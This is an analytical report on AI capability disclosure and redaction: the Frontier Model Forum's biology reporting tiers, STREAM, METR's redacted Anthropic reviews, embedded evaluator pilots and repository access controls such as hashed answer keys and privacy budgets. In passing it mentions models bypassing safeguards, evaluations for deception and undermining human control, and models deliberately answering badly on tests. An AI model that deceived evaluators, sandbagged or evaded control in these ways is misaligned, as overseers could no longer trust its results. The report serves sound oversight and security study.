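Publishers can't answer the question perfectly. A laboratory that releases a harmless result in March doesn't know what another laboratory will release in June, and it can't recall the copies if the two turn out to be dangerous together. The publisher whose report would complete a dangerous combination has the best chance to prevent it. This may seem unfair, since the earlier reports contributed just as much.

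Withholding an item also protects people only if an agent can't reconstruct it from what remains. Some developers of specialised biological AI tools publish only part of the method or data, sometimes to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test, built with SecureBio, of how well coding agents can recreate published tools from limited information. AISI expects agents to do better on this test as their research and programming skills improve. A developer who wants to keep such a tool private may then have to withhold much of its description as well, including details that other scientists need to check the work.

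## What do AI developers and evaluators publish and withhold?

As AI makes scattered reports easier to combine, what publishers withhold matters more. AI companies and evaluators mostly decide what to withhold one document at a time. The rules they follow cover the contents of a report in some detail but hardly mention the other reports that readers can combine with it.

### Three tiers for biology tests

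The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop the most advanced AI models. Its 2025 brief *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, drawn from expert discussions, sorts 18 kinds of information from tests of AI in biology into three reporting tiers. Eight of the 18 may move to a different tier depending on the test results.

| Tier | Who sees it | Usual contents | Contents that depend on the result |
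|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific field, outline of the method, participants, limitations, methods and results for public benchmarks | Models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other developers | In-depth methods | Full threat models, detailed interpretation, ways of improving the model's performance |
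| 3 | Those responsible for safeguards | Training data, private datasets | Specific vulnerabilities |

A threat model is an account of how somebody could cause harm. For the worst threats, the brief recommends keeping the full threat model mostly private, even from trusted networks. In general, it recommends sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so won't create an information or attention hazard.

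Evaluators would normally name the model they tested, but the brief warns them not to "draw undue attention to especially vulnerable models", such as those that are very good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards. It tells them to name a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help fix it. Elsewhere, it tells them not to publish which model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. An evaluator who finds such a weakness in a publicly available model could cite the brief to justify either naming the model or withholding its name.

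One of the brief's rules does cover a combination of facts. Details of how to exploit a particular model by a particular method belong in the private tier, but evaluators can tell trusted networks that some model can be exploited if they name neither the model nor the method. This is like the marking of widget A, whose weight and height were Secret only together. But the brief's rule applies within a single report, and it doesn't require an evaluator to check whether someone else has already published the details left out.

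Evaluators may share a vulnerability from the private tier more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Neither condition makes sharing safe if people have already downloaded the model, since the fix doesn't reach their copies.

The amount of detail in a report can suggest how capable a model is. Some experts the Forum consulted want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check. When a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall risk level. A reader who sees eight long reports and two short ones can therefore guess which two models are the most capable, much as a spy could learn from the projects missing from the Defense Department's bulletins. The harm is small as long as the short reports state the risk level anyway.

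### A ranking that no report contains

Several reports can each comply with the public tier and still produce the ranking that the brief warns against. Suppose a university runs a public biology benchmark on four imaginary models and publishes the scores, as the brief recommends. Each model's developer separately publishes the percentage of misuse requests that its model refuses, which is a high-level finding about safeguards. Reflection AI published a figure of this kind for Beam. A clerk then copies the numbers from these five documents into one table and multiplies the score by the share of requests that the model doesn't refuse:

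| Model | Benchmark score | Misuse requests refused | Useful answers per 100 misuse requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 80% | 99% | 0.8 |
| Birch | 72% | 95% | 3.6 |
| Cedar | 64% | 70% | 19.2 |
| Dogwood | 20% | 60% | 8.0 |

Cedar is the third most capable model, and at least one other model refuses less often. Only the last column shows that somebody with bad intentions would get 24 times as much from Cedar as from Alder, the model with the best score. The clerk identified Cedar as especially vulnerable using only multiplication. The university hadn't drawn attention to it because it never looked at refusals, and Cedar's developer hadn't because it reported nothing about its rivals.

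A keeper who took the brief seriously would leave out the last column and perhaps one of the other two. Leaving them out would protect very little with four models, but it would matter more with 200.

The ranking may also be wrong. Multiplying the two figures assumes that a model does as well on misuse requests as on the benchmark. It also assumes that all four developers used the same requests, which is unlikely. If Cedar's developer wrote harder ones, Cedar may be no weaker than Birch. An expert who knew this would correct the table, making it more useful to both defenders and adversaries.

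### When outsiders need more detail

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, responds to the opposite worry, that companies publish too little for anyone to check their claims. McCaslin and colleagues cite past scandals in which companies used flawed or selective evidence of safety, including Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and Merck's concealment of heart risks from the painkiller Vioxx. An AI company could mislead readers less dramatically by testing a model only with its safeguards on, which would make the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. McCaslin and colleagues argue that good reporting helps governments avoid both too little caution and too much.

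STREAM and the Forum's brief agree on many points. Both want reports to include an example question, the scoring method and a human score for comparison. They differ on the details that outsiders would need to judge whether the developer's conclusion is right:

| Detail | Frontier Model Forum | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| How testers got the model's best performance | Trusted networks, with perhaps the hours spent or a general outline for the public | Public, in enough detail to interpret the score |
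| How the ability could lead to harm | Full threat model for trusted networks only | Public explanation of the threat the test is relevant to |
| What the results mean | General risk level public, detailed interpretation for trusted networks | Public conclusions, with the evidence behind them, what would prove them wrong and any notable disagreements |

The first row matters most. If a company reports only that its model failed a test, readers can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the testers didn't try hard enough. But describing what the testers tried might help someone else draw more capability from the model. The Forum's experts disagreed about this row, and many favoured publication.

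STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, offers a compromise in which a developer can leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as AISI, and include a statement from that body in the report. This helps readers trust the report, because they know that somebody without a stake in the model has seen the missing evidence. But it doesn't show whether the published details are safe when combined with other reports. A body that received withheld details from several companies would be well placed to judge that, but STREAM doesn't give it the task.

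STREAM also makes reports easier to combine, because it requires the details needed to match results from different laboratories correctly. If every developer followed the standard, the table of Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood would contain fewer errors.

Defenders probably gain more from this than adversaries do. Someone choosing a model to misuse can try several and see which one helps, though they risk a ban. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release has to rely much more on the reports, and wrong comparisons could mislead them for months.

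### What ARC Evals cut in 2023

METR is a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. In 2023, when it was called ARC Evals, it published a report on whether AI agents could carry out realistic tasks on their own. It removed the complete transcripts of the agents' runs and more detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses.

ARC Evals had a specific reason to be careful. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 had described some of the group's earlier tests, and the creator of Auto-GPT, an early program that turned a language model into an agent, said this description had been an inspiration. This is a clear case of an attention hazard in a capability report. It is weaker evidence of harm, because ARC Evals thought something like Auto-GPT would soon have appeared anyway. LangChain, a similar project, was older than the group's report and had developed independently.

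ARC Evals made the cuts even though its best guess was that fuller publication would have made the world safer and that most of the people affected would have approved. Some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns, so it erred on the side of caution. It offered to consider requests from safety researchers for the missing material and planned to share some of it with AI companies and policymakers, which is close to what the Forum later recommended in its second tier.

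Deferring to worried reviewers can hold back a lot of harmless material. Suppose five people review a harmless report and each has a 20 percent chance of objecting to it. The chance that at least one objects is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67,

so a group that always defers would cut two thirds of its harmless reports. But if five groups hold the same dangerous information and each decides alone, the least cautious group settles the matter for all of them. ARC Evals had this second problem in mind too, since it asked whether fuller publication would be "unduly unilateralist". A repository contains whatever the least cautious publishers released, however careful the others were.

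METR now handles confidential information more formally, sorting it into six levels, from public to strictly limited within the organisation (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about work on an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Because METR works with several competing companies, these restrictions probably also limit how much information any one employee can combine.

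### Redactions in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore see the information privately and publish what they conclude from it.

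Anthropic gave METR more freedom to publish its work about the company during the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms, which let Anthropic veto it or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback. In October, Anthropic gave a METR team access like that of its own employees and gave up the veto, though it can still require narrow redactions.

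In November METR published the results of a much deeper investigation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions, chiefly that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

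Anthropic redacted nothing from the review it had the power to block, but a great deal from the one for which METR had better access. The reviews therefore differed in access as well as in publication terms. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team had seen data on training, internal test scores and interviews with staff. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence, but it also shows them more information that the company may want to withhold.

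METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had removed, a problem that also affects the notes on classified documents. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), describes every redaction that mattered to the conclusions.

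Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It did not give the risk of helping criminals as its reason. A British parliamentary committee asked about the basis for the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee either the full report or the missing information. White called the information "highly commercially sensitive" and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work harder to verify.

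Helping rivals build more powerful models faster could be dangerous in itself, so the reason may be sincere. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much of the material would have stayed secret on safety grounds alone. White's letter gives one reason for all the redactions and doesn't distinguish facts that are sensitive on their own from facts that are sensitive only in combination. A court applying segregability would want that distinction, because some of the second kind can often be released.

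In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions in METR's report but thinks they were worth accepting if it couldn't have been published without them. He also suggests that Congress subpoena the company for the full version. He takes METR to be hinting that the evidence it could publish makes a weaker case than the evidence it saw. If so, anyone who enters "about twice as fast" in a repository should note that METR relied partly on evidence readers can't see. Otherwise the figure will look no better supported than an estimate from public scores.

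An evaluator can also check whether a company's redactions are justified. For its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had access to the unredacted report. It judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. Perlin found little sign that American judges examine the government's reasons for secrecy this closely.

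OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four research groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and sets rules for publication and for "responsible disclosure periods". The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access and that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

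The pilots are narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says an essential part of the pilot is OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency". Like METR's right to disclose redactions at Anthropic, it lets readers know that something is missing, even though they may not learn what.

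Under both programmes, the company reviews what an evaluator writes about it. METR works in both, so it may one day publish two reports, each cleared by the company it covers, that together reveal more about the two companies than either report does alone. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has an obvious right to read a draft about the other, so only METR could compare the two reports before publication.

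### Weaknesses without names

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The statement names no algorithm, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

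Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so researchers could study the published work without it helping attackers break anything. The December weaknesses affect cryptography that people rely on now, and replacing it takes time. The companies are moving their own systems to the newer post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

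The December statement resembles what Smyth called "the great disclosure", because it reveals that something can be done but not how. It gives anyone searching for such weaknesses a reason to keep going. That drawback was difficult to avoid, since the companies could hardly persuade others to replace their cryptography early without explaining why. The companies also point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research.

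The statement combines two facts as well. If only one company had found weaknesses, readers might have attributed the discovery to luck or to an unusual model. That two companies found them separately within months suggests that a third could too, which neither company could have revealed by describing only its own work. This information helps an adversary decide whether to invest in the search, but it is also the best reason for defenders to hurry.

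Readers can also narrow the possibilities by elimination. The companies exclude the post-quantum standards because defenders need to know which replacements are safe. Suppose 20 widely used algorithms were equally likely candidates, the statement excluded three, and later comments by officials and journalists excluded five more. The chance that any one of the remaining 12 is the weak one would rise from 5 percent to 8.3 percent. That isn't much help, because 12 algorithms are still a lot to search and finding the weakness is the hard part. But each time an official reassures the public about another algorithm, the list gets shorter, even though no single comment looks harmful.

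### What the law requires

California law limits what the largest AI developers can withhold. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires them to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the concerns behind it allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

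New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to publish a safety protocol and let them redact it to protect public safety, but only "to the extent the developer can reasonably predict such risks". A developer can predict reasonably well how readers might use its own protocol, but not how they might combine it with a rival's next report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

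The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter send full reports on their most capable models to the EU's AI Office. They publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and can remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company could meet its public reporting duties in California or Europe with a much less detailed document than STREAM recommends.

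None of these three redaction rules mentions what a document might reveal in combination with others. The term "public safety" in California's rule is broad enough to cover that danger, so a developer could probably redact a figure that looks harmless but fills a gap in someone else's table. The developer would still have to give a reason, and naming the table would point readers to it.

SB 53 mentions aggregation elsewhere, but as a protection. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and from 2027 the office must publish a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about them. Combining incidents hides the details of each one if there are enough of them, but SB 53's main duties apply to only a handful of very large developers. If the office reports three incidents in a year and newspapers have linked two of them to specific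 companies, readers may be able to guess who was responsible for the third.

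## Which access controls could a repository use?

Under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, publishers decide who should see each part of a report. A repository's operators can set similar rules for the whole collection. These rules matter most for material that an adversary's agent couldn't rebuild from public sources, such as expert ratings, confidential incident accounts and unfixed weaknesses.

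| Control | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or blurring shared fields | Joining tables | Joining on another field, or from the original reports |
| Publishing summaries without rows | Ranking and picking out single entries | Trends and general findings |
| Delaying release | Showing open gaps | Attacks on people who haven't installed the fix |
| Vetting users | Easy searching by casual adversaries | Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders |
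| Queries without downloads | Copying everything at once | Rebuilding the collection from many answers |
| Logging | Unnoticed rebuilding | Slow or shared searches |
| Hashing the answers to a test | Reading answers that experts have checked | Guessing the answers, and reading the questions |

### Fields and summaries

Blurring works badly in a small collection. Suppose the keeper replaces each exact figure for the four imaginary models in the previous section with one of two bands. Benchmark scores are either at least 60 percent or lower, and refusal rates are either at least 90 percent or lower. Cedar is still the only model with a high score and a low refusal rate. If there were 200 models and 15 fitted that description, an adversary would have to test those 15 to find the best one. Defenders also lose detail, because Alder and Birch now look the same even though Birch would give 4.5 times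 as many useful answers to misuse requests.

The computer scientist Teresa Lunt argued in *Aggregation and Inference: Facts and Fallacies* (1989) that better database design can solve many of these problems. If only the link between two facts is sensitive, designers can store the link separately and restrict access to it. A repository could list benchmark scores under one set of random labels and refusal rates under another, and give only a few people the key that matches them. This fails if readers recognise the figures. Anyone who knows from the university's website that Cedar scored 64 percent can find its entry in the list of scores without the key.

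Readers can also subtract one summary from the next, as with the averages in the crossword example. If 11 of 39 models had passed a test in May, and 12 of 40 had passed in June, after the repository added one model, the new model must have passed.

### Waiting for a fix

Software security has the most experience with delayed release. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tries to have everyone involved announce a flaw at the same time, and may first give users time to test and install a fix, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. If the software's maker doesn't respond, CISA may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the maker, even without a fix. This deadline stops a company from keeping a flaw secret forever by not responding.

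Delaying a report's release helps only if someone fixes the flaws in the meantime. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, published after the US government launched a software-flaw clearinghouse of that name in July 2026, reports that software makers had fixed only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard. Luta is a security consultancy run by Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on handling such flaws.

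The number of unfixed flaws in a repository is roughly the number that arrive each week multiplied by the number of weeks each takes to fix. If 100 arrive each week and fixes take 10 weeks, the repository holds about 1,000. If AI triples the arrivals and fixes still take 10 weeks, it holds about 3,000. An operator who delays release to make the public collection safer therefore builds up a more dangerous private one.

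Attackers can also study the published fix to find the flaw, then try to exploit it before users install the fix. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes.

### Who gets in, and what they can take away

Vetting keeps out people who would misuse a collection only if it were easy to reach. As the search example showed, those are the people a collection helps most. But each person who passes the check is another way for the data to get out. Suppose each approved user has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking the data or losing a password to a thief. With 50 users, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 5 percent. With 1,000 users it is

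1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A repository's operator can limit the damage from a stolen password by letting users query the data without downloading it. The thief then gets only a few answers before someone cancels the password. A patient user can still copy everything, though. If the repository has 500 entries and each query returns ten, 50 well-chosen queries are enough, which takes ten days at five queries a day.

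A repository operator who logs queries may notice someone working through the whole collection. But a researcher studying trends also has reason to look at every entry, so the operator can't infer the user's purpose from this pattern alone.

Access logs are sensitive too. Starks (2026) reports in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* that in November 2026 US intelligence agencies discovered a breach of an unclassified system for analysing public information. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress pointed out that the material in such a system isn't secret, but an adversary who sees what analysts search for learns their priorities and blind spots. A log of defenders' searches could likewise be more useful to a spy than the capability reports they were reading. Deleting the log every week would reduce that danger, but then the keeper couldn't spot someone copying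 reports over ten days.

### Tests with hidden answers

A test of dangerous knowledge needs an answer key, and a key that experts have checked is a useful guide for an adversary. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the key in hashed form, so that people can check answers against it but can't read it. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string. The same text always gives the same string, but it is impractical to recover the text from the string.

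Each expert writes questions and hashes the answers. An auditor sends the questions to the other experts, who hash their own answers in the same way. Identical answers produce identical hashes, so without seeing any answers, the auditor can keep the questions on which enough experts agree. The auditor publishes these questions with their hashes. A developer hashes its model's answers and counts the matches.

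An attacker can find an answer by hashing guesses until one matches. A yes-or-no answer takes at most two guesses, so the questions need obscure answers with only one correct wording. Bricman also recommends a deliberately slow hash, with settings that allow about one guess a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. Marking a model's answers to 50 questions then takes about 50 minutes. An attacker with 10,000 plausible answers to each question needs about a week per question, and can't reuse hashes from one question on another because each question's text is mixed into the hash.

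That protection is weaker than it sounds. A thousand rented cores would check all 10,000 guesses in ten minutes. A language model that can't answer the question may still include the right answer in its best 100 guesses, which one core can check in under two hours.

Hashed answers can even help someone sort good claims from bad. With a hashed key, the crossword cheat who had 1,024 combinations to try could check each of the ten choices separately and finish in ten minutes. The questions also remain readable, and a list of what experts consider dangerous to know is itself an attention hazard. The method cannot detect a model that deliberately answers badly.

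Publishing only a total score wouldn't solve the guessing problem. Bricman notes that an attacker could change one answer, submit the test again and see whether the score moved.

### Why limits must count queries together

Database researchers encountered the same trick in the 1970s, when a common safeguard was to refuse any question about too few people. In 1979 Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz described how to get around this with a "tracker", a set of extra records added to a forbidden question so that it covers enough people to be answered.

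Suppose a repository of confidential incident accounts refuses any answer based on fewer than five accounts. A user asks for the total losses from October's incidents and learns that 12 incidents cost $9.0 million. The user then asks for the total outside hospitals and learns that 11 incidents cost $7.6 million. The rule allows both answers, but subtracting one from the other reveals that one hospital lost $1.4 million.

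Raising the minimum number of records behind each answer doesn't help much. Denning and colleagues showed that a user with one well-chosen tracker can work out the answer to every forbidden question in a database, even if the minimum is as high as a quarter of the records. In a database of 60 incidents, a minimum that high would block every answer based on fewer than 15, which would make the database much less useful and might still not protect it.

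The keeper has to judge each new question alongside the answers already given. After releasing the October total, the system should refuse the question about incidents outside hospitals, though that question would have been harmless if asked first. A refusal can also reveal information if the system uses the true figures to decide, because a user can work out which figures would have led to a refusal.

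### What a privacy budget protects

Differential privacy, introduced by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2006, gives a precise way to add up what many answers reveal. The system adds random noise to every answer. Let D and D′ be two databases that are identical except for one record, and let M be the method of answering. M has a privacy loss of ε if, for every set of possible answers A,

Pr[M(D) is in A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in A].

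Including a record can make an answer at most e^ε times as likely as it would be without that record, where ε is the privacy loss. For a privacy loss of 0.1, the factor is about 1.1.

Under the simplest rule for combining queries, called basic composition, the losses add. Twenty queries at 0.1 each can total

20 × 0.1 = 2.0,

and e² is about 7.4. Suppose an adversary thinks there is an even chance that a certain company's incident is in the database. One answer can raise that probability to at most 52 percent, and 20 answers to at most 88 percent. These are worst cases, and 20 ordinary questions might reveal much less. The keeper can set a total budget, such as 2.0, and stop answering when users have spent it.

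The guarantee addresses part of the mosaic argument. It limits what the repository's answers reveal about whether a record is present, even if the adversary has read every other document in the world, so the keeper doesn't have to guess what else the adversary has read.

Noise makes answers less accurate. For a simple count at a privacy loss of 0.1, the standard method adds an average error of 10. That hardly matters when counting 10,000 hospital patients, but it makes a count of 12 incidents almost meaningless. A user who asks the same question 20 times, with fresh noise each time, can average the answers and cut the average error to about 2.5. Again, a limit on each query would not prevent this.

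Differential privacy was designed to let people learn general facts. In Dwork's well-known example, a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurer may raise its prices because of the study, but it would have done so whether or not that smoker took part. Similarly, if 400 of 500 test results show that a certain class of model can break into a type of network, removing any one result doesn't change the conclusion. A differentially private answer would protect each result, but an adversary would still learn that this class of model can do the task.

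Hiding such a finding would mean hiding the combined effect of all 400 results. The guarantee weakens with each additional record, so for 400 records and a single query at 0.1, the factor is

e^(400 × 0.1) = e⁴⁰,

which is more than 200 quadrillion and protects nothing. A keeper who wants to hide a general finding has to withhold it.

This makes differential privacy a poor fit for most repositories of capability reports. It protects single records, which are mostly public already, but does not hide the trends that might be dangerous. It is better suited to confidential incident accounts, where a company may want to hide that it was attacked. Even there, the keeper has to choose the right unit to protect. If one company submitted five incidents, hiding its involvement means protecting all five together, so a query at 0.1 per incident uses 0.5 of that company's budget.

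### When users pool their answers

Some controls depend on what a user has already seen. In 1989 David Brewer and Michael Nash described a "Chinese Wall" rule for financial advisers, under which someone who has opened one bank's files can't open a competitor's. A repository could similarly let each user see either the benchmark scores or the refusal rates, but not both. Two colleagues could defeat this by opening one each and sharing what they saw.

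Privacy budgets have the same weakness. If five users each have a budget of 2.0 and share their answers, the total loss can reach 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000. The keeper could make all users share a single budget of 2.0. Divided equally among 100 users, it would give each only 0.02, and a single count would then have an average error of 50. If users instead drew on it in order of arrival, the first few might use it up.

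A simpler option works if the keeper can predict what people will ask. The keeper chooses 20 useful questions, adds noise to the answers once, and gives everyone the same 20 noisy answers. Users who pool them learn nothing extra. The US Census Bureau took roughly this approach when it published noisy tables from the 2020 census. But nobody can ask a question the keeper didn't think of, and those questions are often the interesting ones.

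### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle combines several of these controls, though it collects reports of software flaws instead of capability reports. The White House (2026) announced it in July 2026, under an executive order signed the previous month. The Treasury manages it with help from CISA and the Pentagon, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Its task is to check reports of flaws found with AI, remove duplicates and get the most urgent fixes to those who need them.

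Gold Eagle was launched on VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center had run since 2020 with CISA's sponsorship. Jamison (2026) explains in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that Gold Eagle screens the reports, and those that meet CISA's requirements become cases in VINCE. AI developers, software companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. VINCE also accepts reports from independent researchers. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* lets them use a pseudonym and withhold their contact details from the software's maker.

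VINCE separates its readers by case. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Case Handling* guide, coordinators add the companies concerned to each case and usually add the researcher who reported the flaw. Other companies can ask to join but have to explain why. Participants can talk to each other in the case discussion, while private messages go only to the coordinators. A company with flaws in three cases therefore sees three discussions, and only the coordinators can see all the cases. This is a strong defence against someone combining reports, since no ordinary user has the whole collection. It is weaker within a case, where participants can download the attached files.

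These rules are from the original VINCE, and the details may have changed. French (2026) reports in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* that CISA opened a replacement, VINCE-NT, on 17 September and now hosts it itself. Since 17 November, anyone reporting a flaw to CISA has had to use the new system.

Organisations can also receive information through an intermediary. WaterISAC, which shares security information among American water utilities, told them in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) that it was taking part in Gold Eagle and would pass on information they could act on. Utilities that wanted to join directly had to apply.

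Most of the published protections predate Gold Eagle. Under its disclosure policy, CISA exempts the reports it collects from the process in which US agencies decide whether to reveal a flaw or keep it secret, for example to use in spying. That exemption matters to a company thinking of reporting a flaw, because the Pentagon is one of Gold Eagle's partners. But the White House didn't say in its launch statement whether the exemption covers everything Gold Eagle receives.

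Companies may also have legal protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein, lists confidentiality and protection from lawsuits and regulators, but advises companies to check whether the act fully covers what they do through Gold Eagle. The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. At the launch, a White House official called the project "fundamentally challenged" without renewal, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank reporting its flaws could attract lawsuits or attention from regulators.

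The government left much else unexplained. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists questions still open two weeks after the launch, including who takes part, which infrastructure operators see the findings, how long the findings stay private and whether a software company may warn its own customers. The Record reported that Gold Eagle was already collecting flaws while officials were still building a way to share them without leaks. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* reported that in August Shane Barney, a former government security chief, still found little detail about how companies would be protected. Some secrecy about security arrangements is sensible, but companies can't judge the risk of contributing if they don't know who will read what they send.

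### Grading biological data

A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once people have installed the fix, so Gold Eagle can restrict a report for a while and then release it. Data about viruses doesn't lose its value this way, so whoever holds it has to decide what to restrict indefinitely. That makes it more important to restrict very little.

In February 2026 a group of researchers including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed "biosecurity data levels" in the journal *Science*. The name recalls the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Most biological data would be in the lowest of the five levels, with no restrictions. The higher levels would have increasingly strict controls and cover data from which an AI model could learn how a virus's genes affect traits such as its ability to spread between people.

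VINCE bases access on who needs to help fix a particular flaw, while the biosecurity levels base it primarily on what somebody could do with the data. The levels suit a repository with thousands of readers better, since a keeper can't consider every reader's connection with every entry. But somebody still has to choose the boundaries between levels, which is the same problem as with the 500 missile silos. One measurement teaches a model very little and 100,000 may teach it a lot, so a growing dataset might have to move up a level at some point.

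A repository of capability reports could borrow from both. Ordinary test scores would stay open. A weakness in a model that runs only on its developer's computers could stay restricted until the developer fixes it, as in VINCE. A weakness in a model that anyone can download would need a lasting restriction, because copies without the fix would remain.

### One place to break into

A restricted store of information gives thieves a reason to attack it. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which handled background checks for government jobs, revealed that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people. The files included details of applicants' families, finances and foreign contacts, as well as the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. American officials blamed China.

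The theft also exposed people whose records weren't stolen. The CIA kept its own employees' files elsewhere, but the stolen records covered State Department staff. The Washington Post reported that the CIA withdrew several officers from the embassy in Beijing because China could compare the embassy's staff list with the stolen files to find supposed diplomats who had no file and so might be spies.

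Moussouris expects Gold Eagle to attract the same kind of attention, and the Luta Security article gives the reason: "Why hack a thousand organizations when you can hit one bug jackpot?" Suppose 1,000 companies each hold one unfixed flaw and each has a 1 percent chance of a break-in this year. On average, thieves would get about ten flaws. Adding a central store that holds copies of all 1,000 flaws, with the same 1 percent chance of a break-in, would raise the expected loss to about 20, because the companies still have their own copies. The store would have a 99 percent chance of losing nothing and a 1 percent chance of losing all 1,000 flaws at once, in which case nobody could fix them quickly enough.

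The central repository may be better protected than most companies, but it will also face more capable attackers. In November 2026 somebody broke into part of FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that tracks financial crime. Greig (2026), in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*, reports that investigators had found no evidence of a breach of its databases of bank reports and company owners. The bureau's notice does not connect the intrusion with Gold Eagle, but the Treasury manages both FinCEN and Gold Eagle. The CIA and FBI had also suffered recent breaches, as Bracken (2026) notes in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*.

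Some critics would avoid a central store altogether. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) favours decentralised disclosure, in which people who find flaws deal directly with those who can fix them. No single theft would expose every flaw, but nobody would have the full list that shows which are most urgent.

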